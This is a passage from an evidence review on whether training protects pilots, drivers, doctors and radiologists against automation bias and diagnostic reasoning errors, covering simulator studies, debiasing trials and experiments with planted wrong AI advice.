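- Pilots in the guided group also had to work it out, but received two hints. For example, the instructor asked whether they could find their current heading, and later whether they had looked at the other screen.

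Everyone then heard the solution and practised the same failure again. After a break and a written test, the pilots flew six scenarios, each with one failure. Two of the failures were familiar from the training and four were new. The pilots had to keep using whatever parts of the autopilot still worked and explain after each flight what had failed.

| | Told beforehand | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
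| Failures diagnosed correctly (average) | 48.6% | 51.4% | 74.3% |
| Scenarios solved in time (median) | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Written test (median) | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The benefit came from the hints, since pilots who had to find the fault without help diagnosed about as many failures as pilots who had known the answer in advance. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that the hints kept pilots from searching at random and made them more likely to discover the principle behind the fault. Both exploring groups, but apparently not the control group, had also received a four-step method for tracing a fault. The method alone can't explain the result, because the unguided pilots had it too.

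The guided pilots' advantage did not extend to solving more scenarios in time than the control group. The two exploring groups averaged about 121 and 125 seconds to find the best working mode, compared with 152 for the control group, but only the unguided group's advantage was statistically significant. These averages leave out pilots who never found the solution, so they may make a group look faster than it was if its slowest pilots failed. The groups' median shares of correct diagnoses (42.9%, 57.1% and 85.7%) are multiples of one-seventh, although there were only six scenarios, and the paper contains no explanation for the extra diagnosis.

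The groups did not differ significantly on the written test, so an instructor relying on it would have concluded that the training methods were equally good. Knowing which instruments use a sensor is apparently different from tracing a strange reading back to the sensor that caused it.

Pilots diagnosed new failures about as well as practised ones, although they found the new ones more surprising and demanding. This is a modest form of transfer because the aircraft and autopilot stayed the same. An earlier experiment, reported in *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training* (Van Leeuwen, 2020), compared ten pilots who knew each failure in advance with ten who explored. The explorers did somewhat better on new failures and somewhat worse on repeated ones, which may indicate a trade-off. The differences were not significant, but an experiment this small had less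 than one chance in five of detecting a true effect as large as the ones observed.

The 2024 experiment measured how well pilots understood an autopilot, not automation bias. The pilots expected failures, and after each flight a researcher asked them what had gone wrong. In one scenario, satellite navigation failed without warning, which could have been a good test of omission errors if the pilots had not been expecting failures. Still, the task rewarded something close to discrimination between faulty and working automation, because a pilot who distrusted the whole autopilot and switched it off would have missed the best solution in most scenarios.

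### What a retraining interval means

Pilots take a check when they qualify on an aircraft type and at regular intervals afterwards. Regulations require standardised scenarios, which let examiners judge every pilot by the same criteria but also make the checks predictable. By 2018, regulators in the United States and Europe were also preparing to make training for startle and surprise mandatory. The sessions also give pilots a chance to fly manually, which they rarely do on ordinary flights.

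A rule can set how often an airline must bring pilots back, but the interval is not evidence that the training lasts that long. To test whether training lasts six months, for example, a researcher would have to surprise pilots with an unfamiliar failure at the end of the six months and compare them with pilots who had trained differently. Passing the next standard check would be weak evidence, because all 18 of Casner's pilots handled the familiar emergencies correctly, but many then struggled with the unfamiliar ones.

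The experiments with unpredictable practice and with guided exploration both tested pilots soon after the training, so they don't show how often it should be repeated. Van Leeuwen and colleagues acknowledge that the long-term effects would matter most to airlines. Dutch airline pilots report about three automation surprises a year, most of them presumably harmless. If the benefit of a course lasted one month and pilots took it every six months, it would cover only about one surprise in six. But each minor surprise may remind pilots of what they learned, which would make the benefit last longer than a test after six months without surprises would suggest.

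### When the simulator teaches the wrong lesson

Unrealistic staged surprises can also do harm. In November 2001, an American Airlines Airbus flew into another aircraft's wake shortly after leaving New York. The pilot pushed the rudder hard in both directions until it broke off, and the aircraft crashed. Investigators named the design of the rudder system and the airline's training programme as contributing factors. The programme had included an unrealistic simulator exercise, which may have taught the pilot that wake turbulence called for an aggressive recovery.

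In *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions* (2025), Pennings, Landman and Groen use this accident to introduce negative transfer, in which training makes performance worse. They interviewed ten training experts, mostly from commercial aviation, whose main concerns included rushed courses and instructors who did not understand the limits of their simulators. Pennings and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment in which both too little and too much variety in practice led to negative transfer, so an airline can't assume that adding more surprises will improve a course.

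### Drivers

Car drivers can start using a new automated system without any training. A course could teach them the system's limits, for instance that the car may not brake for an animal in fog, and have them practise taking over the steering and brakes. Instruction mainly improves their understanding of when to act, which a questionnaire can measure, while practice mainly improves handling skill, which researchers can measure by how quickly and smoothly drivers take control.

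Neither test measures automation bias. An alarm that hands over control prompts the driver to act, so a fast reaction shows only skill. To measure omission errors, an experimenter would have to make the car miss a visible hazard without sounding an alarm, after a long period of reliable driving.

Drivers also have to recognise when strange behaviour by the car is correct. Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training*, cites research on antilock brakes from the 1990s, when many drivers were unfamiliar with them. Some drivers were surprised by how the brakes behaved and unintentionally kept them from working, which caused crashes or made crashes worse. A course that showed drivers only automation failures might encourage more of this underreliance.

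Miller proposes an experiment to address this problem. One group of drivers would practise with driver-assistance systems in routine situations only. The other would also practise on ice, in snow and with unexpected obstacles. This second group would see the system miss hazards, react to hazards that don't exist, and protect the driver from dangers the driver can't see. About a month later, both groups would drive again in familiar and new situations, and answer questions about what the system can do.

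The paper proposes a study but reports no results. Testing participants after a delay and in new situations would measure both retention and transfer. The study would not show whether practice works better than instruction, because both groups would practise. To test that, Miller would need another group that only learned about the system's limits. The researchers would also have to score responses to the system's errors and to its correct interventions separately, to see whether participants had learned to tell the two apart or had just become more suspicious of the system.

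Training may not help with some failures. Cars sometimes brake for an obstacle that isn't there, and van Paassen and colleagues note that the driver has no quick way to override this. A well-trained driver may recognise the mistake at once and still be unable to stop the braking.

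## Teaching doctors to notice their own reasoning errors

Some medical teachers have tried to teach doctors to notice when their own thinking may be going wrong, whatever the disease. This is a more general skill than handling the particular emergencies that pilots practise for. The doctors in this research mostly worked without an automated aid, so the results are only indirect evidence about automation bias, but they help to show whether people who have learned about a bias can use that knowledge when they need it.

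### Fast and slow thinking

According to dual process theory, people think in two ways. Fast thinking is automatic and takes little effort, as when a doctor recognises chickenpox at a glance. Slow thinking is deliberate, as when the doctor works out step by step why a patient's blood sodium is low.

Fast thinking relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that people mostly use without noticing. For example, doctors judge a disease more likely if they can easily recall cases of it. This usually works, because they see common diseases often. But they can also recall a disease easily just because they saw a case that morning. If that leads to a wrong diagnosis, the mistake is an example of availability bias.

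Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, has long argued that doctors can learn to catch their own reasoning errors. *Cognitive debiasing 1* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) explains that the various debiasing methods all have the doctor stop relying on a fast judgment and check it with slow thinking. This requires metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. The paper also lists fatigue and mental overload as causes of bias, so doctors may most need this check when they have little attention to spare for it.

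A cognitive forcing strategy is a mental rule, taught in advance, that makes a person stop and consider alternatives. Some rules are questions a doctor can ask about any patient. The Rheumatologist's *Debiasing Strategies* suggests asking what the second most likely diagnosis is, or which diagnosis would be dangerous to miss. Other rules apply to one complaint. An example is to always order a heart tracing, a chest X-ray and a blood test for heart damage when an adult with chest pain gets worse.

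### What the doctor has to notice

Suppose a doctor sees a patient with inflammatory bowel disease in the morning. In the afternoon, another patient describes two months of diarrhoea, weight loss and tiredness, and the doctor thinks of the same disease within seconds. This patient actually has coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten that can cause the same symptoms. To avoid the mistake with a forcing strategy, the doctor must:

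1. Notice that a diagnosis has already formed, ideally before it influences which questions to ask next.
2. Suspect that it came to mind because of the morning's patient.
3. Remember the strategy and ask what else could explain the symptoms.
4. Think of coeliac disease, and know that an itchy, blistering rash on the elbows would point to it.
5. Look for the rash and order the right blood test, even though the first diagnosis still seems plausible.

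Metacognition can prompt doctors to question their reasoning, but they need medical knowledge to tell whether it is wrong. A doctor who has never learned about a particular rash could follow a metacognitive strategy perfectly and still send the patient for the wrong treatment.

The doctor may also never suspect a problem, because a diagnosis prompted by one recent patient can feel as convincing as one based on hundreds. Doctors could ask the question about every patient, but this takes time. Steven Pauker and John Wong, two doctors quoted in Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), wrote that reflective diagnosis is practical only if doctors use it selectively. They also wrote that nobody had shown how doctors could tell when a useful heuristic had become a bias.

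### Croskerry against Norman

Geoffrey Norman, a researcher at McMaster University in Canada, disagrees with Croskerry about why doctors make wrong diagnoses and what to teach them. Croskerry criticised Norman's account in a 2017 letter, and Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2017) answered in *In Reply to Croskerry and to Patel and Bergl*. The case for teaching doctors to override their biases depends on several claims, some better supported than others.

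Advocates of debiasing claim that biased thinking, rather than ignorance, causes most diagnostic errors. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, cite a study of 100 errors in which investigators attributed only about 3% to gaps in knowledge. But investigators who know that a diagnosis was wrong may find bias too readily. Zwaan and others gave experts case histories with two equally likely diagnoses. The experts found twice as many biases when the doctor's choice turned out to be wrong, although the reasoning was the same. They also agreed little on which biases were present.

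Experiments provide better evidence that bias is real. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents (doctors in specialist training) read a Wikipedia entry about one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what seemed to be a separate study, they scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other. The residents are unlikely to have lost any medical knowledge by reading the entry, so it probably made the wrong disease easier to think of. However, the effect is not reliable. An experiment that tried to induce availability bias in 117 residents found no significant sign of it.

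Norman's side holds that both fast and slow thinking produce mistakes. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (2024) attributes these mistakes to a lack of access to the right knowledge. If a doctor who knows about coeliac disease but doesn't think of it counts as lacking access, then availability bias is itself a problem of access, and the disagreement about causes is partly about wording. The two sides still disagree about what to teach, because Croskerry would teach this doctor to question the first diagnosis, while Norman would teach more about the diseases that resemble it.

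Debiasing also depends on slow thinking correcting fast thinking. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, cite their own finding that candidates in a Canadian medical licensing exam reached correct diagnoses faster than wrong ones. This is weak evidence against slowing down, since people take longer over questions they find hard. Three experiments provided a better test by telling some doctors to be thorough and others to be quick. They found no difference in accuracy, although severe time pressure increased novices' errors in another study. Extra time apparently helps little unless the doctor uses it to find something new.

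Finally, doctors must be able to tell which of their diagnoses need a second look. They can do this to some extent. In an experiment by Monteiro and others, residents more often chose to review cases they had misdiagnosed. But they had misdiagnosed half the cases, and they changed only 8% of those diagnoses. If one in eight diagnoses is wrong in ordinary practice and doctors change the same share of them, they would change about one wrong diagnosis per 100 patients.

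### A seminar on forcing strategies

Sherbino and colleagues tested whether a course could do better. Their trial had 191 final-year medical students on four-week emergency medicine placements. In the first week, 145 of them attended a 90-minute seminar on diagnostic errors, which taught them to monitor their thinking, identify a possible bias and counter it. They practised on cases and got feedback. The other 46 students had that time for private study.

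Croskerry has catalogued 32 biases that can affect a diagnosis. The seminar covered two of them, availability bias and search satisficing. Search satisficing means stopping after finding one problem and so missing another. For example, a doctor who finds a broken bone in a patient's hand might miss a dislocated fingertip.

More than three weeks after the seminar, the students took a computer-based exam with six relevant cases hidden among other questions. Two cases had a second diagnosis to find, two looked as if they might have one but did not, and two had an uncommon disease that was easy to mistake for a common one.

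| | Seminar | No seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Identified the uncommon disease | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The middle row shows why researchers need to include cases without a second problem. Students in both groups were at least as likely to see a second diagnosis where none existed as to search for one that did. If a course had only made students search more, they would have found more real fractures but also reported more that weren't there.

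The trial could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller benefit. It was also not randomised. The first eight groups of students attended the seminar and the next three did not, and the two sets came from different school years. On the two cases without a second problem, 77% of the seminar students found the one real diagnosis, compared with 55% of the others. If they did better because they were more able, their lack of any advantage on the other cases is stronger evidence against the seminar.

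Forgetting may not explain why the training failed, even though three weeks is long enough for students to forget a single lesson. In an earlier pilot study, the same researchers tested students immediately after the training and still found no benefit, though that study was small and had no adequate comparison group. Sherbino and colleagues suggest that the training may have failed because novices already reason slowly, as they lack the experience to recognise diseases quickly. If so, a course on avoiding the mistakes of fast thinking might be more useful to experienced doctors, whom this trial did not include.

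Some results favour debiasing courses. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins on diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. Mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors and how to counter them made fewer mistakes on written cases. Chew and others, cited in *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences*, also found that final-year medical students did better than a comparison group after learning about biases, though they did not assign the students at random. In both studies, the researchers built the test cases around particular biases. As with Skitka's briefing on automation bias, a course may help people with cases like these without helping them much at work.

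### Reflection during the diagnosis

Doctors do better when they have a procedure to follow while working on a case. Sílvia Mamede, who wrote the 2013 paper with Croskerry, led an experiment with 36 residents in Rotterdam, *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010). The residents first judged the diagnoses of six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new ones, four of which resembled earlier cases but had different causes. Finally, they returned to those four and systematically re-examined the findings.

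The 18 second-year residents showed availability bias. On their quick first attempt, they scored 1.55 out of 4 on the cases that resembled earlier ones and 2.19 on the others. The 18 first-year residents did better on the cases that resembled earlier ones, scoring 2.03 compared with 1.42 on the others. Having just seen a similar disease seems to have helped them, perhaps by giving them something to compare the new case with.

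Reflection raised the second-years' score on the misleading cases from 1.55 to 2.03 and the first-years' from 2.03 to 2.31. Every resident reflected, so nobody knows how much they would have gained from simply looking at the cases again. They were also following instructions to reflect, so the result is evidence that reflection can work, but not that a doctor who learns the method will remember to use it next month.

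A looser set of instructions had no measurable benefit, even though people did not have to remember it. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) randomly assigned doctors and medical students to solve ten online cases with or without a checklist called SLOW. The checklist prompted them to consider whether they were sure, what data were lacking, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be. People with the checklist solved an average of 2.8 cases, compared with 3.1 for people without it.

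About three-quarters of the people who started the trial dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving 76, fewer than half the number the researchers had planned for. People with the checklist did not take significantly longer than those without it, so some may have clicked through it without thinking.

In separate interviews, doctors who used the checklist said it made them more thoughtful and accurate. A hospital that judged the tool by their opinions would have adopted it. Medical schools often rely on similar self-assessments to evaluate debiasing courses. For instance, residents rated their own knowledge of biases before and after the lecture described in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*.

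### Teaching the features that separate diseases

Mamede's group later tried teaching medical knowledge instead. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, recruited 91 second-year residents from eight Brazilian hospitals for an experiment in three stages:

1. In a two-hour exercise, about half the residents worked on diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea and the others on diseases that cause jaundice. For each written case, they listed the findings for and against several diagnoses and marked those that separated one disease from another. They then compared their answers with those of experts.
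2. A week later, in what seemed to be a different study, they judged whether the diagnoses of several cases were plausible. One was a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis, meant to bring that disease to mind.
3. They then diagnosed six new cases, three with diarrhoea and three with jaundice. None had the disease from the previous stage.

The paper calls residents "immunised" if they had practised on the same group of diseases that the misleading case came from. Their score on the cases it resembled was 0.40 out of 1, compared with 0.24 for the others. They had no advantage on the remaining cases, but those involved the diseases they had not practised on. Sorting the scores by what each resident had practised makes the effect of the exercise easier to see:

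| Average score, from 0 to 1 | Had practised on these diseases | Had practised on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| After a misleading case | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Without a misleading case | 0.41 | 0.36 |

The exercise improved scores by 0.16 after a misleading case and by 0.05 without one. The improvement across both conditions is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the difference between the two improvements is not (p = 0.17). The experiment is therefore better evidence that residents learned to diagnose these diseases than that they became resistant to bias in particular. The distinction hardly matters for a patient. In the dispute, the result supports Norman's recommendation to teach medical content, since the residents improved without any lesson on biases.

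These residents had to remember for a week what they had learned, and nobody told them to use it in the test. Mamede and colleagues say the effect of a single exercise may not last, and that the exercise would probably need to be repeated regularly. The exercise also covers only the diseases that residents practise on. The design can't show whether it helped with other diseases, because every resident did one version of it, so any general benefit would have raised the scores in both columns.

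The 2020 experiment on specific disease knowledge, which involved no course, supports the same explanation. 62 Dutch medical residents diagnosed cases after seeing misleading ones, then took a speed test on which findings belonged to which diseases. The half who were better at recognising distinguishing features gave the misleading diagnosis in an average of 0.35 cases out of four, compared with 0.97 for the other half. Both halves spent about 80 seconds on each of these cases.

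All the residents took about four seconds longer, on average, when a misleading case had come first. They may have sensed a difficulty without training in metacognition, but only those with the relevant knowledge resolved it. Residents who know more may also differ in other ways, such as motivation, so the Brazilian experiment is stronger evidence that teaching these features helps.

### What the reviews found

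An earlier systematic review of 28 studies found that many methods for improving doctors' reasoning had some effect. The methods included courses, checklists, forcing strategies and guided reflection. A 2018 review that O'Sullivan and Schofield cite also concluded that most debiasing methods worked at least partly, but that review included only 13 studies of healthcare professionals, and the studies varied widely in quality.

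In the Brazilian paper, Mamede and colleagues reviewed the field and separated help given during a diagnosis from training given beforehand. They found that the successes came from help during the diagnosis, and that prior training had not reduced diagnostic errors. The trials by Jenkins and by Chew and others are exceptions, in which prior training did reduce errors on written cases. The distinction between help and training explains much of the disagreement between optimistic and pessimistic summaries, because reviewers who count guided reflection as debiasing will find more successes than those who look only at courses.

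A newer review, *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings* (Aylmore, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), adds little about training. It found 21 studies of bias among surgeons, about half of them surveys. In one study, neurosurgeons who completed an eight-week mindfulness programme made fewer errors on a task that measured whether they overlooked things outside their focus. The study did not measure errors in operations, although the review's abstract says mindfulness training and deliberate reflection reduced surgical errors in two studies, including this one.

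Other fields of medicine have even fewer tests. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* cites a review of 77 studies of bias in nursing, only five of which tried to reduce it. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that researchers have mainly studied doctors' thinking in experiments and simulations. The evidence for teaching distinguishing features is promising but comes from written cases, and there is no good evidence that a general course on biases reduces errors with real patients.

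### From a misleading memory to a misleading aid

A doctor who has just seen a case of inflammatory bowel disease and a doctor whose software has just suggested it both start with a diagnosis in mind. Both need to think of alternatives and recognise findings that contradict that diagnosis. Training that helps with one problem might therefore help with the other, but the two problems differ in important ways.

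A course's success against availability bias doesn't show that it can teach doctors when to reject a software aid's suggestion. A doctor can safely disregard the diagnosis an unrelated patient received that morning, because it usually isn't evidence about the current patient. The aid's suggestion is evidence, so a doctor can't safely disregard it if the aid is usually right.

A suggestion on a screen is easier to notice than the influence of a memory. A doctor could learn the rule "before I accept the software's diagnosis, I name one finding that would contradict it and look for that finding". The suggestion would be the cue to apply the rule, so the doctor would not need to sense that anything was wrong. Forcing strategies like this might therefore work better against commission errors than the trials without an aid suggest, though none of those trials tested this.

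The rule would not help with omission errors, because an aid that misses a problem gives no cue. Similarly, after Sherbino's students found the broken bone, nothing prompted them to look for the dislocated fingertip. The seminar had taught them about exactly this mistake, but it did not measurably improve their search.

Knowing the distinguishing features may not be enough either. The AutoCAMS students had learned which readings separate one fault from another, but many still followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. The Brazilian residents had every relevant finding on the page, whereas the students had to open the gauges. Mamede and colleagues point out that doctors with real patients also have to search for information, and that a wrong first diagnosis tends to hinder the search. Teaching the features may therefore do more for people who see contradictory evidence but don't take it in than for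 people who never look at it.

Wrong advice from a colleague is probably more like wrong advice from a program than a misleading memory is. In one experiment that Aylmore and colleagues reviewed, orthopaedic surgeons solved cases that came with an incorrect diagnosis from the referring doctor. The researchers found confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, in 26.3% of the surgeons' initial diagnoses and 19.5% of their final ones. Some surgeons apparently corrected themselves as they worked through the case, but they may be more or less willing to question a program than a colleague.

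## Teaching clinicians about AI errors

Courses on AI for clinicians teach what the software can do, how to word a request to it and how to judge its answer, whereas most lessons on diagnostic reasoning assume that the doctor works alone. The main evidence on whether such a course protects doctors from wrong AI advice comes from a single trial. Every doctor in it had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

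### Forty-four trained doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from 20 June to 15 August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The training covered what these models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

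Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, in person or by video call. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, look at recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left these recommendations unaltered for 22 doctors and planted errors in three of the six cases for the other 22. According to a registry entry for the trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to identify them.

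For each case, the doctors listed possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the answers. The preprint gives these results:

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
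| Score for the most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

The averages appear to cover all six cases, so they would understate the harm the wrong advice did in the three altered ones. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, they differed by about 28 points on the altered ones. And if the advice affected only the 70% who consulted ChatGPT, those doctors lost about 40 points on each altered case.

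The reasoning score may also depend mostly on naming the right disease. The trial's first registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave at most two points for the final diagnosis. The registry entry from the recruiting period gave up to 18. With one finding for and one against each diagnosis, those 18 points would be 60% of the total, compared with about 9% under the original scheme.

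### The missing comparison

The trial is good evidence that 20 hours of AI training did not make doctors immune to wrong advice. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because untrained doctors might have lost 30 points instead of 14, or the same 14. Sánchez (2026) makes the same point in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

Related trials have the same limitation. All 60 doctors in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had AI training, as did all 72 in a 2026 trial in which Qazi's group tested cues about the accuracy of the advice.

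The Pakistani trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, and it also had no doctors working without AI. The 14-point difference may therefore include both the harm from following wrong advice and the lack of help from correct advice. Suppose a doctor would score 70% on a case alone and 85% with correct advice. If ChatGPT is wrong and the doctor ignores it, the doctor still scores 15 points less than a colleague who received correct advice, without having shown automation bias. The preprint attributes the lower scores to automation bias, and some of the difference very probably is, but the trial's design can't show how much.

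To find out what the course changed, a researcher would have to assign doctors at random to take it now or later. The simplest version would add two untrained groups to the Pakistani trial, one given error-free advice and one given advice with planted errors. The course protects people if wrong advice lowers trained doctors' scores less than untrained doctors' scores. Suppose it lowers untrained doctors' scores by 14 points and trained doctors' by seven. With results as precise as the original trial's, an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 60 doctors in each of the four groups, or 240 in total, compared with the 50 that Qazi and colleagues had planned for.

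A better version of the study would have every doctor diagnose some cases with correct AI advice, some with wrong advice and some with no AI, and rotate the cases across doctors so that each appeared in all three conditions. The researcher could then measure separately how much the wrong advice hurt accuracy and how much the correct advice helped. If a course halved both effects, it would only have taught doctors to ignore the AI more often.

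The registry entry put the test within four days of a doctor's enrolment, but doctors enrolled after the course, and neither the preprint's abstract nor the registrations specify how long after. A new trial would have to test separate groups of doctors at fixed intervals after the course, some short and some long.

### A lecture and a chatbot case

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, piloted a much shorter course with 185 second-year medical students who had not yet begun clinical placements. The students heard an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through a diagnostic case in a web application, ranking the possible diagnoses before and after they could consult a chatbot.

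With the chatbot, 65 students (35%) ranked the diagnoses more accurately than before, 26 (14%) less accurately, and the other 94 just as accurately. The overall improvement was statistically significant, and the students who had done worst on their first attempt gained the most. Some of that pattern would appear without any AI, since students with very low first scores have more room to improve than to get worse.

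These numbers describe how students did with a chatbot on one case. Because the abstract mentions no group that skipped the lecture and no later test, the numbers don't measure what the lecture taught. A student who copied the right diagnosis from the chatbot would count as improved without having learned anything about medicine or AI.

The number of students the chatbot misled may be higher or lower than 26. Some of the 26 may have abandoned a good answer on their own when they reconsidered it. Other students may have started with a wrong diagnosis that the chatbot then confirmed, and they would count as unchanged although they had relied on bad advice. To count the students who were misled, a researcher would need to know what the chatbot told each student and how many rejected wrong advice.

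The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those who improved and those who got worse both gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful. But students were not asked whether the influence had helped, so the high ratings from both groups could be accurate. Asking students how confident they were in each change, before showing them the answer, would have been a more direct test.

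### Changing radiologists' attitudes

A course might also work by making clinicians more sceptical. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested a very short intervention of this kind with 92 radiologists, about two-thirds from Iran and the rest from Europe. They read 15 mammograms online and rated each breast on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They could click a button to see what they believed was a real AI's rating, but the researchers had written the ratings themselves. Eight of the 30 ratings were wrong, six of them by a single point.

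Some of the radiologists took part in a separate comparison of ways to explain the AI's ratings. The others were randomly divided into four groups before they started:

- One group watched a video about the strengths of medical AI.
- Another watched a video about its pitfalls and limitations.
- A third watched a video that covered both.
- The fourth watched no video.

The four groups did not differ significantly. Overall, radiologists gave the correct rating 78% of the time when the AI was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

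The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. If the 92 radiologists were split evenly among the four video groups and three explanation groups, each group had about 13 people. The paper also doesn't report the average error for each video. Still, the results give hospitals no reason to expect a short video to solve the problem.

More scepticism might not have helped these radiologists. They were right 64% of the time overall, compared with 73% for the AI, and they were wrong in 70% of the cases where they disagreed with it. The paper's percentages imply that their ratings matched about 78% of the AI's right suggestions and 64% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.4, close to the figure for the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. The radiologists lacked a way to tell which suggestions were wrong, and a video about AI in general could not give them one.

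### Experience is not a course

Other recent experiments on clinicians compare "levels of training", but they mean years of medical training or experience, not courses on AI:

- In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect AI feedback lowered radiography students' accuracy by 9.6 points, compared with 4.8 points for all participants together.
- *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that more advanced training in radiology strongly protected residents against automation bias (an odds ratio of 0.09), but there were only 20 residents.
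- According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, experienced doctors stayed as accurate as before when an AI gave them bad advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to it more.

The last result seems to contradict the Pakistani trial, but the doctors, cases and errors were all different, so comparing the two can't show whether AI courses make doctors easier to mislead. The same problem rules out the more common comparison, in which a reader credits the course because the trained doctors' 14-point loss was smaller than the loss in some other experiment.

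Experience doesn't always protect people either. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with made-up AI suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Even if experience helps, most of it is medical knowledge that a 20-hour course can't teach.

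Controlled comparisons of staff who have and haven't taken an AI course are hard to find. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and cites only one randomised trial, by Qazi and colleagues, on whether training protects doctors. The search was not exhaustive and did not cover nurses.

### Planting wrong advice in teaching cases

Hayden and colleagues recommend combining lessons on AI's limits with chatbot cases and a teacher-led discussion. A teacher could go further by planting wrong advice in some of the cases and revealing it in the discussion, which would be a clinical form of failure exposure.

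People who call for more teaching about AI errors mostly cite experiments in which wrong advice misled clinicians. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a set of guidelines for people who perform ultrasound scans, draws on experiments in mammography, chest radiography and pathology. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends teaching young pathologists early about AI's limits, after finding that AI assistance could lead to serious diagnostic errors. Such results justify looking for a remedy but don't show that any particular one works.

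Some of the arguments also rest on a doubtful explanation of the bias, that people follow AI because they think it is always accurate. *ChatGPT in Medical Education* argues that new doctors will start work with this belief unless they are taught about AI. A lecture could correct the belief, but that might not stop them from following bad advice. The students in Skitka's study followed a faulty aid even though they underestimated its reliability, and the ultrasound guidelines describe clinicians who followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays after being told that the system was unreliable.

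The best evidence that planted errors might do more than a lecture still comes from AutoCAMS, where students could open a gauge and see that the diagnosis was wrong. Checking a chatbot's diagnosis is harder. Sánchez suggests that it takes much the same reasoning as making a diagnosis without help, so a student who has learned to doubt the chatbot may still be unable to find the mistake. A discussion of the planted errors would therefore have to cover the medicine as well, such as the finding that should have ruled out the chatbot's diagnosis.

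The planted cases should include problems that the AI fails to mention. All the errors in the Pakistani trial were wrong recommendations, which test for commission errors. Omission errors may be just as serious. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they read without it, but only 39% when they read with it. In AutoCAMS, practice with one kind of failure did not visibly protect against the other, so a course that planted only wrong diagnoses might not reduce omission errors.

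A course that shows only AI mistakes could also teach clinicians to reject good advice. In a trial by Goh and others, also described by Sánchez, 50 doctors worked on complex cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the doctors gained so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Teaching cases should therefore include some in which the student's first diagnosis is wrong and the AI is right, so that students also practise changing their minds.

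## Teaching people to check chatbot answers

A doctor who doubts a chatbot's diagnosis can examine the patient again, but someone who asks a chatbot about a charity or a news story often knows too little to judge the answer. Doubt alone doesn't tell them what to believe, so courses for the general public have to teach a way to check answers. The best-known method is lateral reading, which means judging a claim or source by leaving it and looking up what other sources say. Researchers first studied it as a way to judge websites, and most of the evidence for it still comes from those kinds of studies.

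### How fact-checkers judge a website

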